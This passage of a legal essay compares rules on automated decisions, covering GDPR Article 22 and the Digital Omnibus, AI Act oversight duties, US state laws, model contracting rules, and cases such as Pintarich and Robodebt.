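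In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle the matter in favour of automation, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Its new Article 22 would say when a firm may take solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The contract exception would apply even if the decision could be taken by other means. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from the campaign network European Digital Rights, objects to both changes. It describes a move from a prohibition with limited exceptions to "a permission with conditions", and argues that the looser test of necessity would give firms much more discretion. The second objection has more substance, because the looser test would change which decisions qualify, while the first is partly about form, since the list of exceptions would stay the same.

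The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament must both agree to the proposal. The Council's first draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), is dated 20 February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed it because it appeared to drop the proposal's changes to the structure of Article 22.

The change to necessity returned less conspicuously, in a recital. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, stated that the text would keep the prohibition and its limited exemptions. Recital 38 would clarify the contract exception, so that a firm need not show that the decision "could be taken only by solely automated processing". The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, makes explicit that a firm may automate the decision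 even if a human could also take it. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the negotiating mandate drafted on 22 June, repeats this point.

The Commission and these Council drafts reach much the same answer on necessity, though the Council puts it in a recital. Courts use recitals to interpret an article, but a recital cannot override the article's wording. "Necessary" is open enough for the Court of Justice to follow the recital. The Court could also hold that the word has the same strict meaning as elsewhere in the GDPR, and firms that had relied on the recital would then be in breach. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises the Council's general approach from the deregulatory side, complaining that it "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and leaves more power with regulators.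 On Article 22 the criticism is fair whichever outcome one prefers. If legislators want the availability of a human to be irrelevant, they should say so in the article, as the Commission did.

According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations*, the June mandate disappeared from the agenda of the ambassadors who were due to approve it, and the work passed to Ireland, which took over the Council's presidency in July. The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the European Union, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* focuses on the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies. Automated decisions attracted far less attention, and the June wording of recital 38 may not be final.

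Parliament has not yet adopted a position. In June two of its committees published a joint draft report which, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee. Members then tabled many amendments, and *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 of those on data protection and online privacy. In October Rudl expected Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can start after that. The date may slip, since *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that talks in Parliament have paused because of a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP. Until both institutions agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies.

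### The loan refusal in case 2

When a bank's app refuses a credit application and no employee takes part, the refusal is a decision based solely on automated processing. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. Article 22 therefore prohibits the refusal unless an exception applies.

The bank will probably argue that the automated decision was necessary for the contract. But its staff already discuss loan conditions with other applicants, so it can hardly claim that it has nobody to read her file. It would lose on the strict view of necessity. On the middle view, it might succeed with a small loan that customers expect within minutes, and the Council's recital would also help it with larger loans. The bank could reduce the risk by letting applicants choose between an instant automated answer and a slower human one,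 and asking for explicit consent to the automated one.

Even when an exception allows a bank to refuse an applicant by automated decision, the bank must let her reach a person who can change the result. If its app offers only a button that reruns the model, the bank is in breach. She can also ask why the model refused her, and under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the answer must be specific enough for her to spot a mistaken entry.

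If the bank relied on an outside agency's score, the applicant may be able to challenge both the bank's refusal and the agency's score. The score counts as a decision by the agency if the bank draws strongly on it, and the agency then needs its own exception. The contract exception does not fit the agency well, because the applicant has no contract with it and never sought one.

A separate rule may give her a simpler route. Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can ask for human intervention whenever an assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing. She can obtain an explanation, state her view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. She need not prove that the decision was *solely* automated, so the lender gains nothing by adding a clerk. The directive does not cover mortgages,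 though, so it would not help if she wanted the money to buy a house. (Credit scoring also brings duties under the EU's AI Act, which are about overseeing the system.)

In the United Kingdom, a bank could refuse an applicant automatically without showing that automation was necessary, as long as it used no sensitive data. The applicant would have to ask for human intervention, and would then be in much the same position as an EU applicant whose bank had a valid exception.

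None of these rules entitles her to the loan. If a reviewer finds that the agency confused her with someone else, the bank should decide again using the correct data, but it may still refuse. She can claim compensation for the lost house only if she proves that the breach caused the loss, which means showing that the bank would probably have approved the loan had it decided lawfully.

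## Human-oversight duties and how they differ from attribution rules

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to individual decisions about people. The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, regulates the systems that produce such decisions, much as product-safety law regulates lifts. Its human-oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that generally make a system high-risk, among them recruitment, border control and scoring the creditworthiness of individuals, so the bank's scoring model in case 2 is high-risk. Other systems are high-risk because they belong to a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. The purchasing system in case 1 is not high-risk, because Annex III does not list buying valves for a factory and the system is not part of a product that needs such an assessment.

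### What the provider must build in

Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

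1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

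For the bank's model, the provider might supply a screen showing the main factors behind each score, an alert when the refusal rate jumps, and a control for setting a score aside. None of the five abilities requires anyone to approve each score before it takes effect. The model could refuse ten thousand applicants overnight without a breach of Article 14, as long as a competent person could notice a fault and stop it. The second ability is the hardest to design for, because a provider cannot make overseers heed its warnings about automation bias.

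### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and follow the provider's instructions for use. It may otherwise organise its staff as it likes. The article sets no ratio of overseers to decisions, so one trained employee could in principle be responsible for a very large number of loans.

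The European Commission's *Article 26* also lists duties that make oversight easier to check afterwards. The deployer must monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists a decision about them. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in EU financial-services law, but this does not satisfy its duty to appoint competent overseers.

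A 2026 amendment relaxed the related duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now support the development of AI literacy among their staff, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to be competent, so a bank could not use the weaker general rule to justify an untrained overseer.

The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, and a bank can comply with one and breach the other. If a trained employee monitors the scoring model but never looks at individual applications, the bank may satisfy Article 26 of the AI Act while its loan refusals remain solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. If a loan officer properly reviews every file, the refusals fall outside Article 22, but the bank still breaches Article 26 when nobody is able to monitor the model.

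### Two people for a biometric match

One requirement in Article 14 is close to a human in the loop in the strict sense. In remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database, the deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. These people may come from different organisations, and one may be the system's operator, according to the recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

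The requirement has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border authorities are among the most likely users of this technology, so the second person may often be missing where a false match would do most harm. Article 26 still provides some protection when police search recorded footage. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output, and a targeted search for a suspect generally needs authorisation from a judge or a comparable authority within 48 hours.

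### The delay to 2027 and 2028

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Articles 14 and 26 will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026 as originally planned. They will apply to systems that are high-risk because of the product rules in Annex I from 2 August 2028.

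Under the transitional rule, if a system is already on the market or in use when the duties begin, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. A bank that installs a scoring model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without assigning the overseer that Article 26 requires, although the GDPR would still apply to its refusals. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

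### American rules that require a person

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, but some states require human involvement in particular decisions. California's rule on health insurance is the strictest of the three considered here. Senate Bill 1120, passed in 2024 and in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. California already reserved such denials to professionals, and the law made clear that insurers could not delegate them to software.

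The restriction covers only decisions against the patient, so an insurer may still use software to approve treatment quickly. This seems a sensible way to limit the amount of human review required, since patients rarely need protection from an approval.

California's rules on automated decision-making technology, made under its consumer privacy act, are broader and weaker. They cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A business must tell people in advance that it uses the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception is for businesses that offer an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. The rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business avoids them if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other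 relevant information, and has authority to change the result.

Colorado's approach covers more decisions in which a human has the final say. Its 2024 AI statute would have imposed broad governance duties on firms that used high-risk systems, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes as a narrower framework of transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. Suppose a landlord's employee reads a tenant-screening score, checks the application and then decides. Her involvement may take the decision outside California's rules, but the Colorado statute may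 still apply because the score influenced her decision.

According to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), when an automated decision tool is used in an adverse decision in Colorado, the deployer must explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language within 30 days, and tell the affected person how to request meaningful human review and reconsideration. That person may also have incorrect personal data corrected. The privacy organisation EPIC points out that human review is available only in some cases and that the law exempts many industries likely to use these tools. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026), but until 2030 firms generally have 60 days to cure a breach that was neither knowing nor repeated.

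Zweifel-Keegan (2026) noted on 20 November in *A view from DC* that California's decision-making rules and the Colorado statute both start on 1 January 2027. Enforcement in Colorado is less certain. xAI sued over the earlier statute in April 2026, and Mills (2026) reported in October in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended. The attorney general has still continued to prepare rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained that businesses had only a statement that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", and asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. The complaint has some force, because firms cannot train reviewers to a standard that is not yet final. But the delay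 would also postpone the review that the legislature promised to people who receive adverse decisions.

### Two kinds of rule

These duties differ from the attribution rules in almost every respect that matters in a dispute.

| | Attribution rules | Human-oversight duties |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whose act is it? | Could a suitable person monitor, correct or stop the system, or review its output? |
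| When they apply | Once the system has acted and someone relies on the act or disputes it | Mostly during design and use; for review on request, after an adverse decision |
| Whom they address | The parties to the act, and the court that has to identify them | Providers and deployers |
| Whom they protect | Mainly the person who relies on the act, such as a supplier | People whom the system affects, whether or not they have a contract with the deployer |
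| Sanction | None as such; the act belongs to the user, and other law determines the consequences | Fines and orders to correct or stop; under some laws, compensation or a fresh decision |

Attribution rules and oversight duties should be kept separate mainly because they protect different people. A supplier who receives an order can see who sent it but not whether the sender trained an overseer. If attribution depended on oversight, the supplier would bear the risk of a failure inside another firm. If attribution satisfied an oversight duty, a bank could answer every complaint about an unmonitored model by accepting that the refusals were its own, which would do very little for the applicant.

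### How the 2024 Model Law keeps them apart

UNCITRAL deliberately separated oversight duties from attribution rules in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. The Model Law creates no duty to have a person oversee an automated system. UNCITRAL's guide leaves such requirements to regulations on the ethical use of AI, and Article 2(2) preserves any rule on the "design, commissioning, operation or use" of automated systems. Commissioning includes configuring, training and testing a system.

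UNCITRAL calls Article 2(2) a "give way" clause, meaning that another rule prevails over the Model Law if the two conflict. Such rules, which include data-protection law, AI regulation and laws that protect consumers or other weaker parties, may restrict or prohibit automation for some transactions. The non-discrimination rule does not prevent this, since a legislator may have reasons specific to automated systems for requiring, for example, a human-centred design.

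The situation is harder when the other statute requires an overseer but does not address the validity of contracts. A party cannot challenge the contract solely because no person reviewed it, since Article 5 excludes that ground. It could instead argue that the contract fails because the firm broke the statute. The Model Law does not settle that argument, so the outcome depends on the statute and general contract law.

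Under Article 10, a party that breaks a rule does not escape the consequences solely because it used an automated system, unless the law provides otherwise. If consumer law requires a shop to show the full price and its chatbot leaves out a fee, the shop cannot defend itself by saying that no employee wrote the message. UNCITRAL also intends the article to cover failure to perform a contract, so a seller whose system wrongly cancels a delivery is in the same position as one whose clerk did it.

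UNCITRAL had considered going further and requiring operators to ensure that their systems complied with the law. It dropped this duty when it shifted its focus from operators to contracting parties, because the operator may be an outside company that is not a party to the contract. The resulting rule creates no new duties but stops parties from using automation to avoid existing ones.

### The European Law Institute's combined approach

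The European Law Institute's 2022 principles cover recognition, attribution and human involvement. Principle 2 contains the non-discrimination rule, Principle 3 attributes a decision to the operator, and Principle 7 assigns the risk of harm to the operator. Principles 9 and 10 require proportionate oversight and human review of some significant decisions. The operator is roughly the deployer, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell identifies the operator by its control over the system's risks and the benefit it receives.

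Putting the rules together shows, as the Model Law does not, how attribution can encourage oversight. An operator that must accept its system's decisions and pay for the harm they cause has a reason to watch the system even if no regulator requires it. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell therefore relies on Principles 3 and 7 as incentives and, unless a legislator sets specific rules, would leave the frequency of oversight largely to the operator's assessment of the risk. This reasoning seems convincing for a purchasing system, whose mistakes cost the firm that installed it. It is much weaker for a lender, which may lose almost nothing when its model wrongly refuses a good applicant. Oversight duties are most useful where the deployer does not bear the losses its errors cause.

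Under Principle 8, a firm that makes people exercise their rights through an automated process should also let them do so through a person. In one example, a policyholder wants to report a change that would lower her premium, but the insurer's app offers only a fixed list of changes and hers is not on it. She needs someone who can receive the information, and a right to have decisions reviewed would not help because no decision has gone against her.

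The combined text is less clear about the effect of a breach. Under Principle 1, the operator must ensure that its system complies with the law that would apply to an equivalent human process. Under the commentary, a system that operates "in full compliance with applicable law" receives legal recognition, which could suggest that a system in breach loses it. But under the commentary on Principle 2, a decision that breaches the duties of transparency, explanation and human review remains valid unless a statute provides otherwise. The second passage is more specific and should probably prevail for oversight duties. On this reading, Principle 1 still matters for defects that would also affect a human decision, such as an automated seizure of a debtor's accounts that ignores the legal exemptions.

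### After a breach

Suppose a firm uses a high-risk recruitment program without any trained overseer, and the program rejects one candidate and sends another a job offer, which he accepts. The law attributes both acts to the firm. The breach of Article 26 can lead to four results, several of which may occur together.

The most direct consequence of a breach is a fine. Once the duties apply, a deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures. Providers that breach their own duties face the same maximum. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority, which considers how many people the breach affected, how negligent the firm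 was and what it did to reduce the harm. The fine goes to the state and does not change either candidate's position.

The rejected candidate may want damages instead, but the AI Act gives her no right to compensation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made some claims for harm caused by AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. She therefore has to claim under national law. German law, for example, allows a claim for breach of a statute that was meant to protect the claimant, but courts have yet to decide whether Article 26 is such a statute. Even if it is, she has to show that a competent overseer would probably have noticed the fault and that she would then have got the job. If the firm kept logs, they would help her show this.

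A fresh decision by a person may be worth more to her than a lawsuit, but the AI Act does not entitle her to one, despite its emphasis on oversight. It entitles her to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects her and no other EU law already gives her that right. To have a person decide again, she needs Article 22 of the GDPR or, in Colorado, the right to reconsideration.

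Nullity, the fourth possibility, would affect the successful candidate most. If the contract were void because nobody oversaw the program, he would lose his job over a breach he knew nothing about. The AI Act does not provide for nullity, so the result depends on national rules about contracts that breach a statute.

Those rules start from the purpose of the statute. In Germany, a sale made after a shop's legal closing time is normally valid, because the legislature wanted to regulate opening hours and had no objection to the sale itself. English law reached a similar result in *St John Shipping v Joseph Rank* (1957). A shipowner overloaded his vessel to carry more cargo and paid a fine. The owners of some of the cargo then refused to pay part of the freight. The judge ordered them to pay, because the statute punished overloading but did not make the contracts of carriage unenforceable. The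 unmonitored recruitment program resembles the overloaded ship. The firm's breach lies in how it operated, and a fine deals with that without depriving other people of their contracts.

Legislators can expressly invalidate something when they want to. Colorado's new law voids contract clauses that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory automated acts, and Holland & Knight (2026) advise firms to consider this change when they review their contracts with AI vendors. Voiding these clauses serves the rule's purpose because it stops a deployer or developer from passing on the cost of its own discrimination.

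California's health-insurance rule is harder to classify than the AI Act. Its wording governs who may make the determination, which goes further than requiring someone to watch the system. Arguably, then, a denial made by software is invalid. The insurer would still be responsible for the message its system sent, but it could not rely on that message to refuse payment. The patient would not automatically have an approval, because a professional would still need to decide the request.

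### Can the manufacturer escape a bad bargain?

The manufacturer in case 1 cannot rely on the AI Act, because its purchasing system is not high-risk. But suppose a national statute required a trained employee to oversee every system that places large industrial orders. Suppose also that the manufacturer ignored the statute, its system ordered 500 valves, and the market price fell by half the next day. Could the manufacturer refuse the valves by arguing that its own lack of oversight made the contract void?

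In a State that has enacted the 2024 Model Law, the order remains the manufacturer's act, and Article 5 excludes an objection based only on the lack of human review, so the manufacturer would have to rely on the breach of the statute. Article 10 only partly answers that argument. It prevents the manufacturer from blaming its system for a failure to pay under a binding contract, but the manufacturer is arguing that no binding contract exists.

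General contract law provides the stronger answer. The hypothetical statute regulates how the buyer runs its system and does not prohibit the sale of valves, so the contract would probably remain valid under the reasoning about shop hours and overloaded ships. If a court thought that the statute also protected the supplier, the supplier might be able to avoid the contract, but the manufacturer still could not. Under Dutch law, an act that breaches a rule protecting only one party is generally voidable, and only by that party. French law similarly reserves some claims of nullity for the person whom the rule protects. German courts can also refuse to let a party rely on its own wrongdoing where this would be contrary to good faith.

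This protection is incomplete. In 2013 the German Federal Court of Justice considered a contractor who had paved a driveway for cash without an invoice, in breach of the statute against undeclared work. The customer knew this and meant to profit from it. The court held the contract void, so the contractor was not liable to the customer for the defective paving, even though he had broken the law himself. A statute that made unsupervised orders void for everyone could let the valve supplier escape liability in the same way, particularly if the supplier knew that the buyer had no overseer. That is a good reason for the statute to state who may rely on a breach, or to impose fines and leave the contract valid.

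The breach may also weaken the manufacturer's other defences. If its system had ordered 5,000 valves by mistake, the manufacturer might invoke Article 8 of the Model Law. That article helps only if, among other things, the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected the order. Information about how the system works can be relevant to that question, although UNCITRAL accepts that a user may not readily understand it. A manufacturer that left a warning about duplicated orders unread would find it hard to argue that it could not reasonably have expected the mistake.

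## Automated decisions by public authorities

A public official, unlike a private company, can do only what the law allows. The statute that creates a power usually names the person who may use it, such as the Commissioner of Taxation or the Secretary of State. If the legislature gave the power to a person, a computer may not be able to use it lawfully.

Named office-holders have never had to decide every case themselves. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal accepted that civil servants may decide in a minister's name, because no minister could deal personally with thousands of cases. Many statutes also let office-holders delegate their powers to subordinates. But these rules pass power from one person to another, and judges have disagreed about what happens when a machine produces the result.

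### The letter to Mr Pintarich

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, concerned a letter that a tax official sent without reading. Joseph Pintarich had filed several years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told him that he owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to waive the interest. Statute gave that power to the Commissioner of Taxation, but it had been delegated to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart.

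The two men spoke by telephone in early December. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for this in writing so that he could show his bank. According to Celantano's note of the call, Pintarich was to pay the tax itself while the office considered the interest. Celantano then typed details into one of the office's letter templates, and the system generated and sent a letter that he never saw. In it, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, including estimated interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich relied on the letter to borrow money and paid on time. The office later told him that it had sent the letter in error, and by August 2015 it was claiming another A$361,000. In 2016 it waived part of the interest.

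Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest when it sent the letter, and could not decide again. Two of the three judges agreed with his reading of the letter but dismissed his appeal. In their view, a decision to waive interest requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and express it. Celantano had reached a conclusion about the payment date but none about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he could not waive more than A$75,000. The letter therefore announced a decision that nobody had made. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such cases were unlikely to arise often. Under the objective test in contract law, a firm that sent a customer the same letter might well have been bound by it.

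Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that a decision usually involves human thought, but said the legal concept "cannot be static" when departments already use computers to decide cases in bulk. He would have asked whether the official's conduct was within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. If Celantano had dictated a letter and then signed a faulty typescript without checking it, the office could not have disowned it, and Kerr saw no difference when the error came from a template. A tax demand sent by a dog catcher would be different, because nobody could take it for a decision with legal effect.

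Kerr's test seems better for people who rely on official letters, since they cannot find out what the sender was thinking. The majority still had a valid concern, because the Commissioner could waive interest only if satisfied that certain conditions were met, and nobody had considered them. A court could protect those conditions by treating the letter as a decision that could be challenged for the mistake, but the tax office chose not to argue this. Under German tax law, which takes a similar approach, a notice takes effect with the content the taxpayer receives, and the office may then correct an obvious slip or, within limits that protect the recipient, withdraw an unlawful benefit.

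Pintarich was left with a bank loan and a further tax bill. Kerr noted that the bank might also have suffered, because it had lent the money after seeing the letter. On appeal, Pintarich tried to argue that the letter was a binding contract, or that the tax office was estopped, meaning it could not go back on a statement he had relied on. All three judges refused to consider either argument because he had not raised them at trial, so it remains unknown whether either would have succeeded.

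Sladen Legal's *Pintarich* (2018) reports that on 17 October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had insufficient prospects of success. Huggins's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) recounts that a senator then asked the tax commissioners how taxpayers could trust the office's letters. One commissioner promised steps to make computer-generated letters reliable.

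### Statutes that let a computer decide

Legislatures can remove much of the doubt by expressly providing for computers. In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 (*Use of computers*, 2009 version) allows the Secretary of State's decisions to be made by one of his officers or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The section authorises the computer directly, rather than treating its decision as the officer's own, and the officer need not look at each claim.

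Australian statutes usually use a legal fiction instead. They let an agency head arrange for a computer to make certain decisions, and a "deeming provision" treats each decision as the agency head's own. Under the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises departments on drafting legislation, a system needs express statutory authority to make an administrative decision under an Act, and the statute must nominate someone with ultimate responsibility for the decision. Huggins cites a 2017 count of 29 provisions that let computers decide. By 2024 there were 46, according to Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*.

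A deeming provision settles whether a computer's output is a decision and whose decision it is, much as Articles 5 and 7 of the 2024 Model Law do for a contract. But it might not have helped Pintarich, because such provisions usually apply to decisions that an agency has arranged for a computer to make, and nobody at the tax office had arranged for a letter template to be used to waive interest.

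The decision may still be unlawful for other reasons. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, warns that a lack of human oversight in the British welfare system may amount to unlawful delegation or fettering discretion. An official fetters discretion by applying a fixed rule when the law requires her to consider the individual case.

### Robodebt and the reforms since

Australia's best-known failure of automation was Robodebt, a scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. From 2015 the government took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging would show A$1,000 of income every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden earnings while on benefits and would have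 to prove otherwise.

The scheme wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). In a Federal Court case in November 2019, the government conceded that it could not lawfully establish a debt from averaged income alone. The lack of human review was only part of the problem, since an official using the same averages would also have acted unlawfully. But a person looking at the payslips might have noticed that the method made no sense for casual workers, and without computers the government could hardly have repeated the mistake so many times.

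A Royal Commission reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the government had asked the Attorney-General to lead work on the framework, so there was still no general statute three years after the Royal Commission's report.

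Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026. It would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). The government is working on its own safeguards, so it is unlikely to support the bill.

Agencies have also disclosed little about the automation they already use. In January 2026 the federal information regulator published a review of the websites of 23 agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions. According to iTnews, only four disclosed that they did so.

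Parliament has meanwhile extended automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with disabilities. The bill, as introduced in May 2026, allowed computers to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. Including states of mind seems to respond to the majority's reasoning in *Pintarich*, because a program could then satisfy a condition that would otherwise require someone to think. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian statute that expressly automated discretionary decisions. They also objected that the bill would make automated decisions harder to review.

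The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes the power more narrowly, as covering "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments". An amendment in July requires the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. Under the Senate's August changes, summarised in the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the agency must tell people why they owe a debt, give participants 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover it. This safeguard could have helped Robodebt's victims. Neither summary lists a restriction on automating discretion. The bill became law on 20 August 2026.

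Including a person in an automated process may change little, as a dispute about aged care shows. Human assessors collect information about an older person's needs, but a program determines the level of funding and the assessors cannot override it. According to iTnews, people had requested 834 internal reviews of the program's decisions, and the Senate had passed a bill to let assessors override them. The lower house had not passed the bill by July 2026.

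### Bound and discretionary decisions

German law distinguishes between bound and discretionary decisions, a line that the NDIS legislation crosses. A decision is bound if the law determines the result once the facts are known. Brennan and colleagues give the example of a benefit for everyone whom a particular database lists as a citizen, where a clerk or a computer can look up the name without exercising judgment. A decision is discretionary if the official may choose between lawful results, as when a statute provides that she "may" waive a charge.

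Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has a margin of assessment when the law leaves it to judge whether a vague condition is met, as when an examiner grades an essay.

German tax offices follow a separate code that lets them assess tax automatically unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. One such reason is that the taxpayer has written an explanation in the return's free-text field. This rule addresses a weakness in the distinction between bound and discretionary decisions, because even a bound decision can depend on facts that do not fit the boxes on a form.

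A legislature can also turn a bound decision into a discretionary one while the software stays the same. Australia's employment department used an automated system to cancel the benefits of jobseekers who did not meet their obligations. A 2022 change in the law gave officials discretion over cancellation, but the system kept cancelling payments automatically, and in 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the department planned to resume some of the suspended penalties in late October 2026, citing IT changes and better guidance and training.

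The argument for keeping discretion with people is that a program applies criteria chosen beforehand, whereas discretion exists so that an official can depart from them. Against this, officials also follow guidelines, often quite rigidly. Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled on automated decisions in judgment 2270 of April 2019. The education ministry had used an algorithm to allocate teaching posts, and some teachers were sent to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted. The Council approved of automation for standardised procedures that involve no discretion, but found for the teachers because nobody could establish how the algorithm had reached its results.

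In judgment 8472 that December, the Council saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion, but it set three conditions. People must be able to learn that an authority uses an algorithm and to understand its logic, a human must be able to confirm or overrule the result, and the algorithm must not discriminate. This approach lets an authority exercise much of its discretion when it writes the rules. That is plausible for allocating teachers, where the relevant differences between candidates are mostly known in advance. It seems less plausible for a power to relieve hardship, which legislators grant largely because they cannot list every kind of hardship beforehand.

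### Sweden's permission and France's conditions

Sweden permits automated decisions much more broadly. Under section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, a decision may be made by one official, by several together, or automatically. An authority needs no further statute for each type of decision, and the section does not exclude discretionary decisions. The authority must still be impartial, investigate the case properly and usually give reasons. This makes the law simple for authorities to apply, but the legislature need not consider whether a particular decision is suitable for automation.

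France also allows authorities to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm, but under stricter conditions. In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, the Constitutional Council upheld this rule, partly because the authority has to define the criteria in advance. The authority must disclose that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features on request. If the explanation would reveal certain protected secrets, the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone. It also may not decide an appeal solely by algorithm, and the algorithm may not process sensitive data.

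The Council also ruled that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. This does not clearly exclude a model that learned from data but stopped changing before the authority approved it. But the authority must also be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and in a form she can understand, how the algorithm worked in her case. Many learned models would probably fail that requirement.

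In France, a solely automated decision has been null since July 2020 if it does not mention the use of an algorithm. Elsewhere, the consequences of breaching these duties are usually less certain. In Germany, for example, an administrative act is void only if its defect is especially serious and obvious, or in a few listed cases, so an automated act that breaches section 35a would probably remain in force until someone had it annulled.

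### The tax notice in case 3

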